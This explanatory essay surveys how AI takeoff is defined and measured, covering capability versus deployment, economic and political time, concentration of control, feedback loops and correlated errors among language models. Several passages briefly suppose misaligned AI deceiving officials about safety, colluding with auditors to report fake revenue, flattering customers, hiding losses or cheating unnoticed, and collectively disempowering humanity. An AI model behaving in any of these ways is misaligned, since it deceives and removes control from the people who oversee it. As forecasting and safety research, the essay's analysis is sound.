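"Discontinuous" is a strong word for the steps in this example. Grace measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once, and by that measure 7.5 points is modest, since it would have taken six months at the old rate. The jump would be large if the company also withheld its best models for a year. At the tripled rate, the next release would then improve by 45 points, or three years of progress at the old rate.

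The effect also disappears if releases speed up as much as research does. With growth at 45 points a year, a release every 20 days and a lag of one month, outsiders would again see steps of 2.5 points and trail by 3.75 to 6.25. AI might help companies test and release models that quickly. But some of the delay is time that people need to examine a model. If a company cut their month of testing to ten days, the public would have more current information about its models, but the models would have been examined less carefully.

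## The case for separating capability from deployment

A company could release its best model to everyone on the day it finished training, along with complete test results, and daily life might still change very little that year. Hospitals would need time to connect the model to their records, and regulators might forbid it to prescribe drugs. In such a world, takeoff may be well under way if the term refers to what AI can do, but may hardly have begun if it refers to what AI changes.

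Anyone who predicts the speed of takeoff has to say what is taking off. Writers have chosen the ability of the best system, world economic output, and AI's share of that output. Two people who choose different measures can disagree about the speed of takeoff while expecting the same events. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed separate names for two of these quantities. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve, and impact takeoff is how quickly its actual effects in some domain grow.

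### Takeoff as economic growth

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed in terms of world output, which currently doubles about every twenty years. By his definition, quoted by AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. Even in a slow takeoff, output would grow by about 19 per cent a year during the four-year doubling.

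Christiano reasoned that worse versions of a technology usually come first and are already useful. He expected weaker AI to make the economy grow by, say, 50 per cent a year, probably some years before stronger AI could make it grow by 100 per cent. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already transformed, rather than one that looked like 2018.

His definition is more about the shape of growth than its duration. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) restates it as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. By his figures, the five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below two, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of roughly two to three.

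Steady progress in AI can still produce a fast takeoff by this definition, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI accounts for 2 per cent of world output, and AI output grows fivefold every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output grows by 11 per cent in the first year and 39 per cent in the second, then more than doubles in the third. It grew by only about two-thirds over the four years before that doubling. The AI sector grew at the same rate throughout, but at first it was too small to be noticeable in the total.

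In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann avoids this problem by measuring AI's share of economic activity directly. His takeoff starts when autonomous AI systems account for, say, 10 per cent of global economic activity and ends when they account for 90 per cent. He does not start it at human-level AI because machines and people have such different strengths. By the time AI matches humans at their best tasks, it will probably be far ahead of them at most others, so "human-level" would come near the end of the transition.

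Baumann's measure and Christiano's can give different results. If AI replaced nearly every worker but produced no more than they had, the transition would be complete by Baumann's measure, but there would be no takeoff by Christiano's. Both measures depend on people using AI. Baumann suggested in a footnote that if capable AI went unused, one could instead ask what share of the economy it could take over.

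Some economists still define takeoff by its effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, mostly national statistics such as productivity growth and electricity generation. In June 2026 the lab rated seven of them neutral, three as mild evidence of takeoff and two as strong evidence, and saw no decisive evidence overall. The strong evidence came from capital's share of income, and from software and research as a share of business assets. The lab compares recent values with what it would expect if each trend had gone flat in 2010, so a series that was already rising can score as strong evidence by continuing to rise. Although Epoch AI's capability index had by then been climbing at its faster rate for two years, someone who watched only the economy would have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

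### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

Economic growth may also come too late to be a useful signal. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advancing AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and may follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

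Kokotajlo lists several ways the point of no return could come first. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction could afford one as its secret strategist. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. A misaligned system might bring about the point of no return without conquering anything, just by persuading officials that its developers' safety method had worked and that the researchers who wanted more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected people would presumably be saying the same already.

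Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the industrial revolution had not started and world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed this, citing figures that showed world population growth rising from 0.09 to 0.18 per cent a year by 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument still held. He had also warned against relying heavily on such analogies. The precedent shows at most that power can shift greatly while growth is still very low.

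Another commenter made a better historical argument, citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring, so they may reduce output at first. Growth could then be weakest when firms are adopting AI most energetically.

According to Kokotajlo's later review of the post, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy each generation, and the economy could benefit from it, before a substantially better one existed. Their disagreement depends mainly on whether deployment would keep up with development in this way. If deployment takes six months and a much better generation arrives every three years, growth should give plenty of warning.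 If deployment takes three years and new generations arrive every six months, the systems in wide use will be six generations old.

Kokotajlo wanted to replace Christiano's definition with one based on conditions leading up to the point of no return. Takeoff would be slow to the extent that there were warning shots, varied AI systems, widespread concern about risk, many leading projects, and a world already changing rapidly and strangely. These conditions are worth asking about, but a takeoff could easily have three of them and lack the other two, and it is not obvious what anyone would then learn from hearing it called slow. Kokotajlo saw it as an advantage that his definition encourages people to wonder which conditions will hold, but that seems to be a reason to name them separately.

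### What "could readily" means

Davidson agreed that GDP is a lagging indicator, but kept it as a measure of impact because it correlates with military power and technological progress. GDP can also diverge widely from AI capability. In his growth model, if the stock of machines, buildings and technology stayed fixed, an infinite supply of AI thinking would raise output only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical materials.

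Davidson measured capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so it includes a plumber diagnosing a boiler fault but not turning the wrench. He weighted each task by the total amount people earned from doing it in 2020.

Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. AI can "readily" perform a task if it would be profitable to do the engineering and change the workflow, and if organisations could finish that work within a year by making it a priority. AI could readily automate the task if there is also enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

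The word "could" makes this a measure of capability. If insurers could profitably set up an AI system within six months to handle claims, the task counts, even if every insurer leaves it to people for another decade. AI might therefore be able to automate 20 per cent of tasks, or 100 per cent, while doing almost no work.

Astral Codex Ten explains "can automate" as being smart enough in theory, but Davidson's definition is stricter. If insurers had to spend four years reorganising their records before AI could do a task, that task would not yet count as one AI can automate, however clever the system was. The measure therefore depends partly on the state of the world. If the insurers reorganised their records for some other reason, AI's capability would rise on this scale even if the AI had not changed. Capability in this sense is also hard to measure, and Davidson acknowledged that nobody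 could straightforwardly observe most of his quantities.

Later modelling has kept a similar separation. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, puts the growth of computing resources in one module, the tasks that AI can automate with them in another, and the economy in a third. The economy then feeds money back into AI, so deployment affects capability too.

### Three years and ten years

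Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier starting point than Bostrom, who measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson thought the bigger disagreement was about how long it would take to get from AI that is below human level but already hugely important to human-level AI. In 2023 his median for this period was about three years. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that it would take less than three months, 25 per cent that it would take less than a year and 80 per cent that it would take less than ten years, and he called these probabilities "still very much in flux".

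The three-year figure depends mainly on how much harder the second milestone is than the first. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to train as AI at the first milestone. If the effective compute in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, covering that gap would take 5.7 years. It would take two years at a hundredfold a year, and three years at a little over twentyfold. He thought growth would probably exceed fivefold and might reach a hundredfold, as investment rose and AI took over part of AI research.

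If the systems were aligned, Davidson weakly expected the actual use of AI, as opposed to its capability, to take about ten years to rise from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent.

Impact takeoff is slower than capabilities takeoff only if deployment takes longer for the last tasks that AI becomes able to automate than for the first, and it is faster if deployment takes less time for the last tasks. An equal delay for every task postpones impact without changing how fast it grows. Suppose that AI could readily automate 20 per cent of tasks in 2030 and practically all of them in 2033. If deployment took five years for every task, AI would be doing 20 per cent of them in 2035 and practically all of them in 2038, still three years apart.

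| Delay for the first 20% of tasks | Delay for the last tasks | AI does 20% of tasks | AI does nearly all tasks | Length of impact takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 2035 | 2038 | 3 years |
| 2 years | 9 years | 2032 | 2042 | 10 years |
| 8 years | 6 years | 2038 | 2039 | 1 year |

Davidson's first reason for expecting slow deployment was that new technologies such as computers and the internet typically take decades to affect GDP growth noticeably. This is weak support for his ten years, because the same delay might hold back the first tasks as much as the last. His two better reasons are that workers and organisations that AI is about to replace will try to block it, and that people will be cautious about handing over decisions, even to systems they have strong evidence to trust. Both kinds of resistance should grow as AI takes on more, since far more people would object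 to AI running a government than to AI sorting invoices.

The opposing considerations make the last row of the table more plausible. A developer that had kept its best AI for its own research would have a strong incentive to deploy it once that research stopped yielding much, and might by then have superhuman systems to offer. Such systems might also overcome obstacles that stopped weaker ones, for example by honestly convincing regulators that wider use would cure diseases. Davidson was not confident about which considerations would prevail.

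### Where impact keeps up, or overtakes

Davidson made an exception for AI research itself, where he expected impact to follow capability fairly closely. Regulation is less likely to get in the way, and developers have strong reasons to use their own systems. The work also suits AI. In *How quickly AI could transform the world*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he said that most of it is "stuff that you can do on your laptop". The people who install chips in data centres are a small exception.

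This makes slow deployment elsewhere less reassuring. Hospitals and courts might take ten years to adopt AI while its developers adopt it in weeks, and the developers' adoption determines how soon much stronger systems exist.

The other exception is misaligned AI, whose impact Davidson expected to grow faster than its capability. Human decisions about deployment would at first limit what the systems changed, but would no longer do so if the systems collectively realised that they could disempower humanity, and tried. In an extreme case, regulation keeps AI's economic effect near zero until the day AI takes over. Capability might have grown smoothly for years beforehand, but somebody who tracked only impact would not have seen that growth.

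In 2023 he gave about a 15 per cent chance to a milder version of this worry, in which AI is adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when some AI first becomes able to disempower humanity. The $3 trillion excludes AI's contribution to AI research. At the time, estimates of annual AI revenue were commonly between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Davidson did not go higher than 15 per cent because $3 trillion a year corresponds to automating only about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60 per cent, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it could disempower anyone. Developers would also be trying to make AI profitable and to stop it from seizing power. But the 6 per cent is the share of tasks AI actually does, while the 60 and 85 per cent are shares it could do. If deployment were delayed long enough, AI could reach those higher levels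 of capability while still doing only 6 per cent of tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI. Davidson described it as especially non-robust.

His later work has concentrated on capability. In a summary of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. These estimates measure progress at recent rates and assume that the gains come from better software alone. They don't cover change in the rest of the economy, which would be small in that year if his ten-year guess for deployment is roughly right.

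Davidson, with Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, has also described slower routes, in which AI improves chip technology or eventually the whole process of producing chips. These routes require physical deployment, since AI cannot expand chip production without changing factories. In their paper for Forethought, they expect an explosion in software to concentrate power in one company or country, and an explosion across the whole chain of production to spread it among many countries and industries. The gap between capability and impact would be largest in the software explosion, which would also leave the fewest people in control.

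### Expecting AGI soon and change slowly

Separating capability from deployment helps to explain why many people who now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five or ten years are not very worried about AI. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any cognitive task. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests that these people also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the real world. On her account, their disagreement with people who are more worried is still mostly about timing, but it has shifted from when AGI will arrive to how quickly the world will change afterwards.

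Cotra measures this by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

On a fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. On a slow view, AI must automate factories and chip production before the feedback becomes strong, so physical changes appear earlier and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics hold neither view and instead think automated science would speed up research modestly or only prevent stagnation.

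A country with a six-month lead in AI may be able to impose its will on all the others if that lead is worth a century of weapons development, but probably not if it is worth only eight months. Someone who expects the technology of 2100 and that of 2200 to arrive a year apart will also see the case for slowing down differently.

Cotra presents her account of the sceptics as a suspicion and cites no survey, and part of the disagreement she describes may be about definitions. She notes that people with the shortest timelines often use "AGI" to mean less capable AI, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. For example, someone might call a competent AI office assistant AGI in 2027 and expect superintelligence in 2040, a takeoff of thirteen years. If they reserved the term for AI that can automate science, and expected that in 2037, the same forecast would give a takeoff of three years.

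Her yardstick also measures impact, so it groups together two kinds of sceptic. One expects AI to match human scientists and then improve only slowly. The other expects AI to far surpass them soon, but thinks experiments, construction and law will delay its effects for decades. Both would forecast nearly the same progress in batteries and spacecraft through the 2030s, but only the second has reason to worry about what a company might do with a vastly superhuman system in the meantime.

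## Other dimensions that have been proposed

Writers have suggested many other ways takeoffs could differ, often in only a few lines. The largest collection comes from *Poll*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2021. Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021) asked which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes. Their examples included takeoff speed, homogeneity and the "alignment tax", which is how much harder it is to build an aligned AI than an unaligned one. They excluded variables that matter but aren't useful to think about, such as whether AI will be aligned in the distant future.

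The question received 28 answers. Kokotajlo and Nabeshima wrote at least eleven of them themselves, so the answers are closer to a list of ideas than a survey of opinion.

### Entries in the poll

Public availability is whether people other than the developers can use the most advanced systems, for example by renting them. Suppose five companies publish complete test results for their best models but keep the models for their own use. Outsiders may know nearly as much about the models as they would if anyone could rent them, but a small firm or a criminal can't use them. Nabeshima thought that wide access could also raise economic growth.

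Risk awareness is whether most of the relevant people believe, when it matters, that AI is a serious threat to humanity's survival. Governments might believe or dismiss the same alarming test report. Someone suggested also asking whether the relevant people expect extreme benefits. This seems right, because an official who fears AI but expects it to cure ageing may still want to go ahead.

Value-symmetry is whether AI is equally useful for different goals. Today's training methods work best for goals that are easy to measure, so AI might become much better at raising a company's profits than at making people's lives go well. Hubinger proposed a way to measure this in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. Suppose picking at random from the best fraction q of possible actions would serve some goal about as well as the AI does. The AI's optimization power for that goal is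 −log₂ q bits. If it matches the best 1/1,024 of actions for making money, it has 10 bits for that goal, and if it matches only the best eighth for making people happy, it has 3 bits for that one. AI is value-symmetric if the standard deviation of its optimization power is small across the goals people might want it to pursue.

The measure ranks actions instead of counting results, so it can compare an easy goal with a hard one. It depends on how the possible actions are weighted, and Hubinger wanted to give simpler actions more weight. A reader pointed out that this weighting makes good ways of serving a complicated goal rarer, so an AI could appear uneven just because some goals take longer to describe. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this.

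His example is an AI that does whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it to do. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI serves all these aims equally well, he can pursue them together. If it is much better at making money, he may give it a lot of power to do that, either by choice or because rival companies are doing the same, and his other aims lose out in the long run. The AI obeys him in both cases, so it is aligned in the usual sense in both. Hubinger thought this property especially relevant to homogeneous or unipolar takeoffs, presumably because everyone then depends on systems with the same bias. Carlsmith similarly worries that even if alignment is solved, values such as beauty and the prevention of suffering might lose to values that favour growth and power for their own sake.

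Kokotajlo's "craziness" is how strange the world has become by the crucial period. Two takeoffs might both last five years, but one might end with today's armies and institutions mostly in place, while in the other, new technologies have upset the military balance twice and nobody can follow events without AI assistance. A plan made at the start might still work in the first takeoff but probably not in the second. Craziness is hard to measure because it combines the pace of events, the effect of new technology and the usefulness of existing strategies.

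Readers disputed several entries. One was whether a single organisation or many would control AI, which is close to locality. Kokotajlo had thought its importance uncontroversial and was surprised when someone voted it down, though others later voted it strongly up. He guessed that the critics cared more about reducing the alignment tax, and that this work would be the same with one developer or twenty.

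Steve Byrnes proposed considering how much advanced AI will depend on special hardware. If it runs well on ordinary AI chips, many organisations could run it, but if it needs a machine that only one company can build, a government might control it for a couple of years. Another participant thought the answer was too predictable for the question to be worth asking, and offered to bet that custom hardware would give less than a tenfold speedup over what other major AI companies use. Byrnes put the chance of an overwhelming speedup from quantum computing below 5 per cent.

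A third dispute was about whether AGI will arrive while the technology behind it is custom-built, an ordinary product or a commodity. The proposer thought the product stage would be the most dangerous because many firms could then afford to compete. A critic objected that every technology starts out custom-built, so AGI must arrive at that stage. The reply was that AGI could be an improved version of an existing product, just as the first vehicle faster than a horse could have been a new model of car rather than a new invention.

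### Variables from takeover scenarios

Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin started from whole scenarios instead of single variables. *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* summarises their two posts, which compare seven scenarios in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. Three variables distinguish all seven: whether capability jumps suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. Clarke and Martin also listed other variables that they found generally useful.

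Agency is the degree to which an AI system has large-scale goals in the physical world and can carry out long plans by itself. According to one poll answer, takeoff could be slower with systems that only respond to requests than with equally capable agents, because the former have to wait for people to think between steps.

Generality is how broad a system's abilities are. A system that is superhuman at persuasion and mediocre at everything else might win elections for its owner, but unlike a generally capable system, it would need people to design its successor. All seven scenarios involve highly agentic and general systems, so agency and generality do not distinguish them. Clarke and Martin included both dimensions for completeness, and wanted more stories about takeovers by narrow agents.

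Competitive pressure is how strongly companies or states feel compelled to use dangerous systems so as not to fall behind. In one of the scenarios, by Christiano, a factory AI colludes with auditors to report revenue that does not exist. After such a scandal, five equally advanced companies might withdraw similar systems, or each might patch the fault and carry on for fear of losing customers to the other four. Clarke and Martin argue that this variable matters most in slow takeoffs. A scenario in which takeover takes years and produces visible accidents needs a reason why people keep deploying the systems, while one in which it takes a few days needs an extremely capable AI but little explanation of why nobody stopped it.

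The last variable is when and how a takeover becomes irreversible. In one of Christiano's stories, there is no definite point, because people delegate a little more to AI each year until they have lost control. In another, the point comes during a war, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack, when some automated systems fail and set off failures in others. AI capabilities can follow the same path in both stories until control is lost, but a government would need to watch for gradual dependence in the first and prepare for an emergency in the second.

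### Three kinds of concentration

Locality may need to be split into separate dimensions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had said he now preferred to ask whether takeoff would be concentrated in one organisation or distributed among many. Barnett (2024) replied in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* that "concentrated" could mean three different things.

One proposed dimension is concentration of development, where a few organisations produce most of the leading models. A second is concentration of service provision, where a few companies run the models for everyone else. If three developers license their models to hundreds of hosting companies, development is concentrated but provision is not. A third is concentration of control, which depends on who decides what the systems do. Even if three companies develop and host every leading model, control could be spread among a billion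 customers who choose the models' tasks, or held by the president of the United States.

In 2024 Barnett saw clear signs that AI development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that provision was too, but he found that control was more diffuse. He argued that people who fear that powerful AIs will all merge into a single misaligned agent are assuming concentrated control, and that such a merger is less likely if many users direct and fine-tune the systems for different purposes.

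A commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* objected that how concentrated control is depends on how concentrated development and provision are. If either is concentrated, the companies concerned can cut off everyone else's access, and the commenter expected them to do so during takeoff. If both are diffuse, control will be diffuse too. Barnett replied that customers can have practical control over things they rent. Amazon could in principle take back its servers, but it depends on the revenue and lets customers choose what software to run. Contracts and law might give people the kind of control over a hosted AI that they have over money in a bank.

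The answer is convincing for ordinary business, but less so for a takeoff, when a developer may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Barnett acknowledged that a developer might seize control without losing much. He would then say that people had misjudged how concentrated control was, and that the distinction still held. This is fair as a matter of definition, but people may not learn who controls the systems until someone tries to take them back.

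### Where the feedback comes from

Forethought classifies intelligence explosions by the part of AI development that feeds back into better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in that order, each adding to the earlier ones.

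The loops differ in their delays and in how likely progress is to keep accelerating once AI does the work, which depends on whether doubling the research input more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought uses an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of output requires 1.78 times as much research as the one before. If the AI workforce doubles along with output, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. At 0.8, each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last.

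| Loops at work | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the US, and possibly a single company |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip firms in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands |
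| All three | Years to build new factories | About 90% | Many countries and industries, probably including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The last row starts most slowly but has the most room to grow. Forethought estimates that software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, chip technology by about 6, and production on Earth by about 5.

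In one rapid scenario from Forethought, software alone improves AI by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips. In a gradual scenario, better software and chip technology are not enough to accelerate progress, which continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until new factories speed it up. Governments outside the United States would have little influence over the first, while a country with mines, power stations and permissive building rules could be essential to the second. The classification therefore gives a further reason to expect speed and locality to go together. Forethought calls the choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary", since each could be divided further. The software loop, for example, includes both training a new model and prompting a finished one differently, which takes far less time.

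### Economic and political time

Baumann, who measured takeoff by AI's share of economic activity, also questioned whether its speed should be judged in calendar time. If brain emulation or biological enhancement had already made the whole world move twenty times faster, far more would happen during a one-year takeoff than happens in a year now.

Baumann suggested economic time as an alternative to calendar time. One economic year is the time it takes world output to grow by about 3.5 per cent, which is its present annual growth, so a takeoff during which output quadruples lasts forty economic years. If output grows by 15 per cent during one four-year takeoff and doubles during another, the first lasts four economic years and the second twenty. Political time measures changes in values and in the relative power of people and institutions. A four-year takeoff that overturned most governments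 would last much longer in political time than one that left them much as they were. Baumann found it plausible that takeoff would be fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time.

Economic time has no meaning when growth is zero or negative, as he noted, yet an economic collapse could bring a lot of political change. Political time is even harder to define. If power shifts at random instead of in a steady direction, the total change grows only with the square root of time, so ten ordinary years would produce about three times as much change as one.

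Economic time is also misleading when AI itself causes the growth. If AI makes output sixteen times larger in two years, the takeoff lasts eighty economic years and looks very slow, even though legislatures have had only two years to respond.

### What the proposals describe

These proposals describe several kinds of things. Homogeneity, value-symmetry, agency and generality are properties of the AI systems. Locality, Barnett's three kinds of concentration, public availability and competitive pressure concern the actors who build, sell or use them. Visibility and risk awareness concern observers. Economic time, political time and the choice between capability and impact change how takeoff is measured, and the point of irreversibility is an alternative endpoint for the measurement.

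Two proposals don't fit this scheme well. Forethought's loops describe what drives a takeoff, and craziness describes the state of the whole world. The groups also overlap, because a developer's choice to keep its models private affects both who can use them and what observers can learn.

Few of the proposed dimensions are taught in introductory material. *Takeoff*, a section of CeSIA's textbook, adds only homogeneity to the usual three. It compares a homogeneous takeoff to a field planted with a single crop, which is easier to manage but more vulnerable to a single disease. According to the textbook, current language models show hints of such a takeoff, since many share the transformer architecture (a standard design for neural networks) and learn from similar data.

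## Are the leading systems alike, and in what respect?

Rohin Shah asked Hubinger "homogeneous in what?" and thought people should nearly always say "homogeneous in X". In 2020 he guessed that AI systems would share algorithms but differ in the data developers used to fine-tune them.

This distinction exposes a gap in Hubinger's argument. The cost of training and the habit of copying give developers reasons to use the same algorithms, but Hubinger then assumes that systems with the same algorithms will be similarly aligned. Shah thought alignment would depend a good deal on fine-tuning, and developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, differently for different tasks. Suppose a company rewards one copy of a model for high customer ratings and another for trading profits. The first might learn to flatter customers and the second to hide its losses.

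Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do every job people want from it. After that, fine-tuning merely shows the system which job to do. Whether the system tries to do what people ask or pursues some other goal, it will do the same in a call centre as on a trading floor. The training that makes the system general would then determine its alignment, and he expected that training to be much the same everywhere.

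Shah asked whether this already applied to GPT-3. Hubinger thought it would apply at roughly the point where a system becomes a coherent "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, but he was quite uncertain. Shah doubted that systems would become like this. Their disagreement about fine-tuning therefore depends on what training produces. Fine-tuning may leave a stable goal unchanged, but if a model is a loose collection of habits, fine-tuning can replace some of them and make two variants of the same model differ in alignment.

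Another commenter expected similar learning algorithms but different trained models, since fine-tuning might turn a model into more or less a different one. The commenter also asked whether Hubinger had an argument that nobody could fine-tune an aligned system into a misaligned one, or was just assuming that everyone would be careful. The question is fair, because somebody might misalign a system on purpose.

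Shah nevertheless agreed that AI systems would probably be similarly aligned, because people would put effort into aligning them. But his reason leaves more room for separate failures, since one developer's efforts can fail while another's succeed.

### Whether larger networks behave more alike

A researcher whom Hubinger mentored later looked for technical support for his view, and offered two arguments in a post on the Alignment Forum. One concerns variance. Suppose that a developer trains many networks, each on a fresh sample of data, and has all of them predict the same quantity. Their average squared error splits into three parts:

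expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the networks' average prediction and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance between each network's prediction and that average, so it measures how much the networks differ. Noise is the part of the error that no model could remove.

Statisticians traditionally expected variance to grow with model size, because a large model can fit the random quirks of its training sample. Several studies from 2020 and 2021 found that variance grows only until the network is about large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then falls. Beyond that size, repeated training runs give more similar results as networks get larger. In one study the remaining variance was around 0.001, so a typical prediction was about 0.03 from the average.

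The other argument is that neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. If this bias largely determines which solution a network reaches, the starting weights and the details of the training method should matter little, and separate runs should produce networks with similar properties.

The post includes several caveats. The variance results may not hold for other designs and tasks, and the theory behind them assumes unlimited data and a fixed ratio of examples to measurements per example. At some ratios, variance keeps rising. The small differences that remain might also be the important ones, and nobody has defined homogeneity precisely enough to say how small they must be for systems to count as homogeneous. The author was even more sceptical of the simplicity argument, because a preference for simple functions probably doesn't explain everything about a trained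 network.

Both arguments are also mainly about repeating one training procedure. They are evidence that OpenAI would get a similar model if it ran the same training again, but weaker evidence that OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek will get similar models from different data and rewards. Average error can also hide rare behaviour. Two programming systems might write equivalent code for 999 tasks in a thousand and differ on the one where cheating would go unnoticed.

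### Mistakes in common

Researchers can test directly whether existing models behave alike, but how often the models agree is a poor measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time will often agree just because both are usually right, even if they have nothing else in common.

Suppose that on 100 questions both models are right 73 times and both are wrong 13 times, while each is right alone 7 times. They are both right or both wrong on 86 per cent of the questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would both be right on 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68 per cent. The adjusted score is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

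(0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

A score of 0 means the models are as alike as independent models would be, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. In this example, the second model is wrong on 13 of the 20 questions that the first gets wrong. If the models were independent, it would be wrong on only 4, so it would be much more useful for checking the first model's work.

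Geirhos and colleagues introduced this score in 2020 for programs that classify images. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score ignores how confident the models are, and that it treats two models as identical if both are always wrong, even when they never give the same wrong answer. The paper's version counts two errors as agreement only if the answers match, and weights each answer by the probability the model gives it. Under this version, the score of the two models above would fall from 0.56 to about 0.41 if they chose the same wrong answer on half of their 13 shared errors, every question had four options, and each model was certain of its answers.

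Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A preliminary check suggested that switching from transformers to another architecture might not make the errors much more diverse.

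Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
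|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement comes from shared ancestry. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which added vision to a related language model, gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 per cent of their shared errors, even though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

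More accurate models also agreed with each other more often. On Helm, a pair agreed about 13 percentage points more often when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 points. On Hugging Face, the effect of accuracy was about 5 points, slightly less than that of a shared developer or a shared base architecture.

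The comparison with random answers probably exaggerates how alike the models are. People who write multiple-choice tests include tempting wrong answers, so two students who have never met will often choose the same one. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the trend with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two good models may both give the correct answer and be marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors as it gets better. The trend may still be real, but these problems are reasons not to treat it as a direct measure of shared blind spots.

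Shared errors can still have practical consequences. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the twentieth power). When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20 per cent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the increase may not be entirely due to error, but an applicant whom one model underrates cannot count on another firm's model to rate them more accurately.

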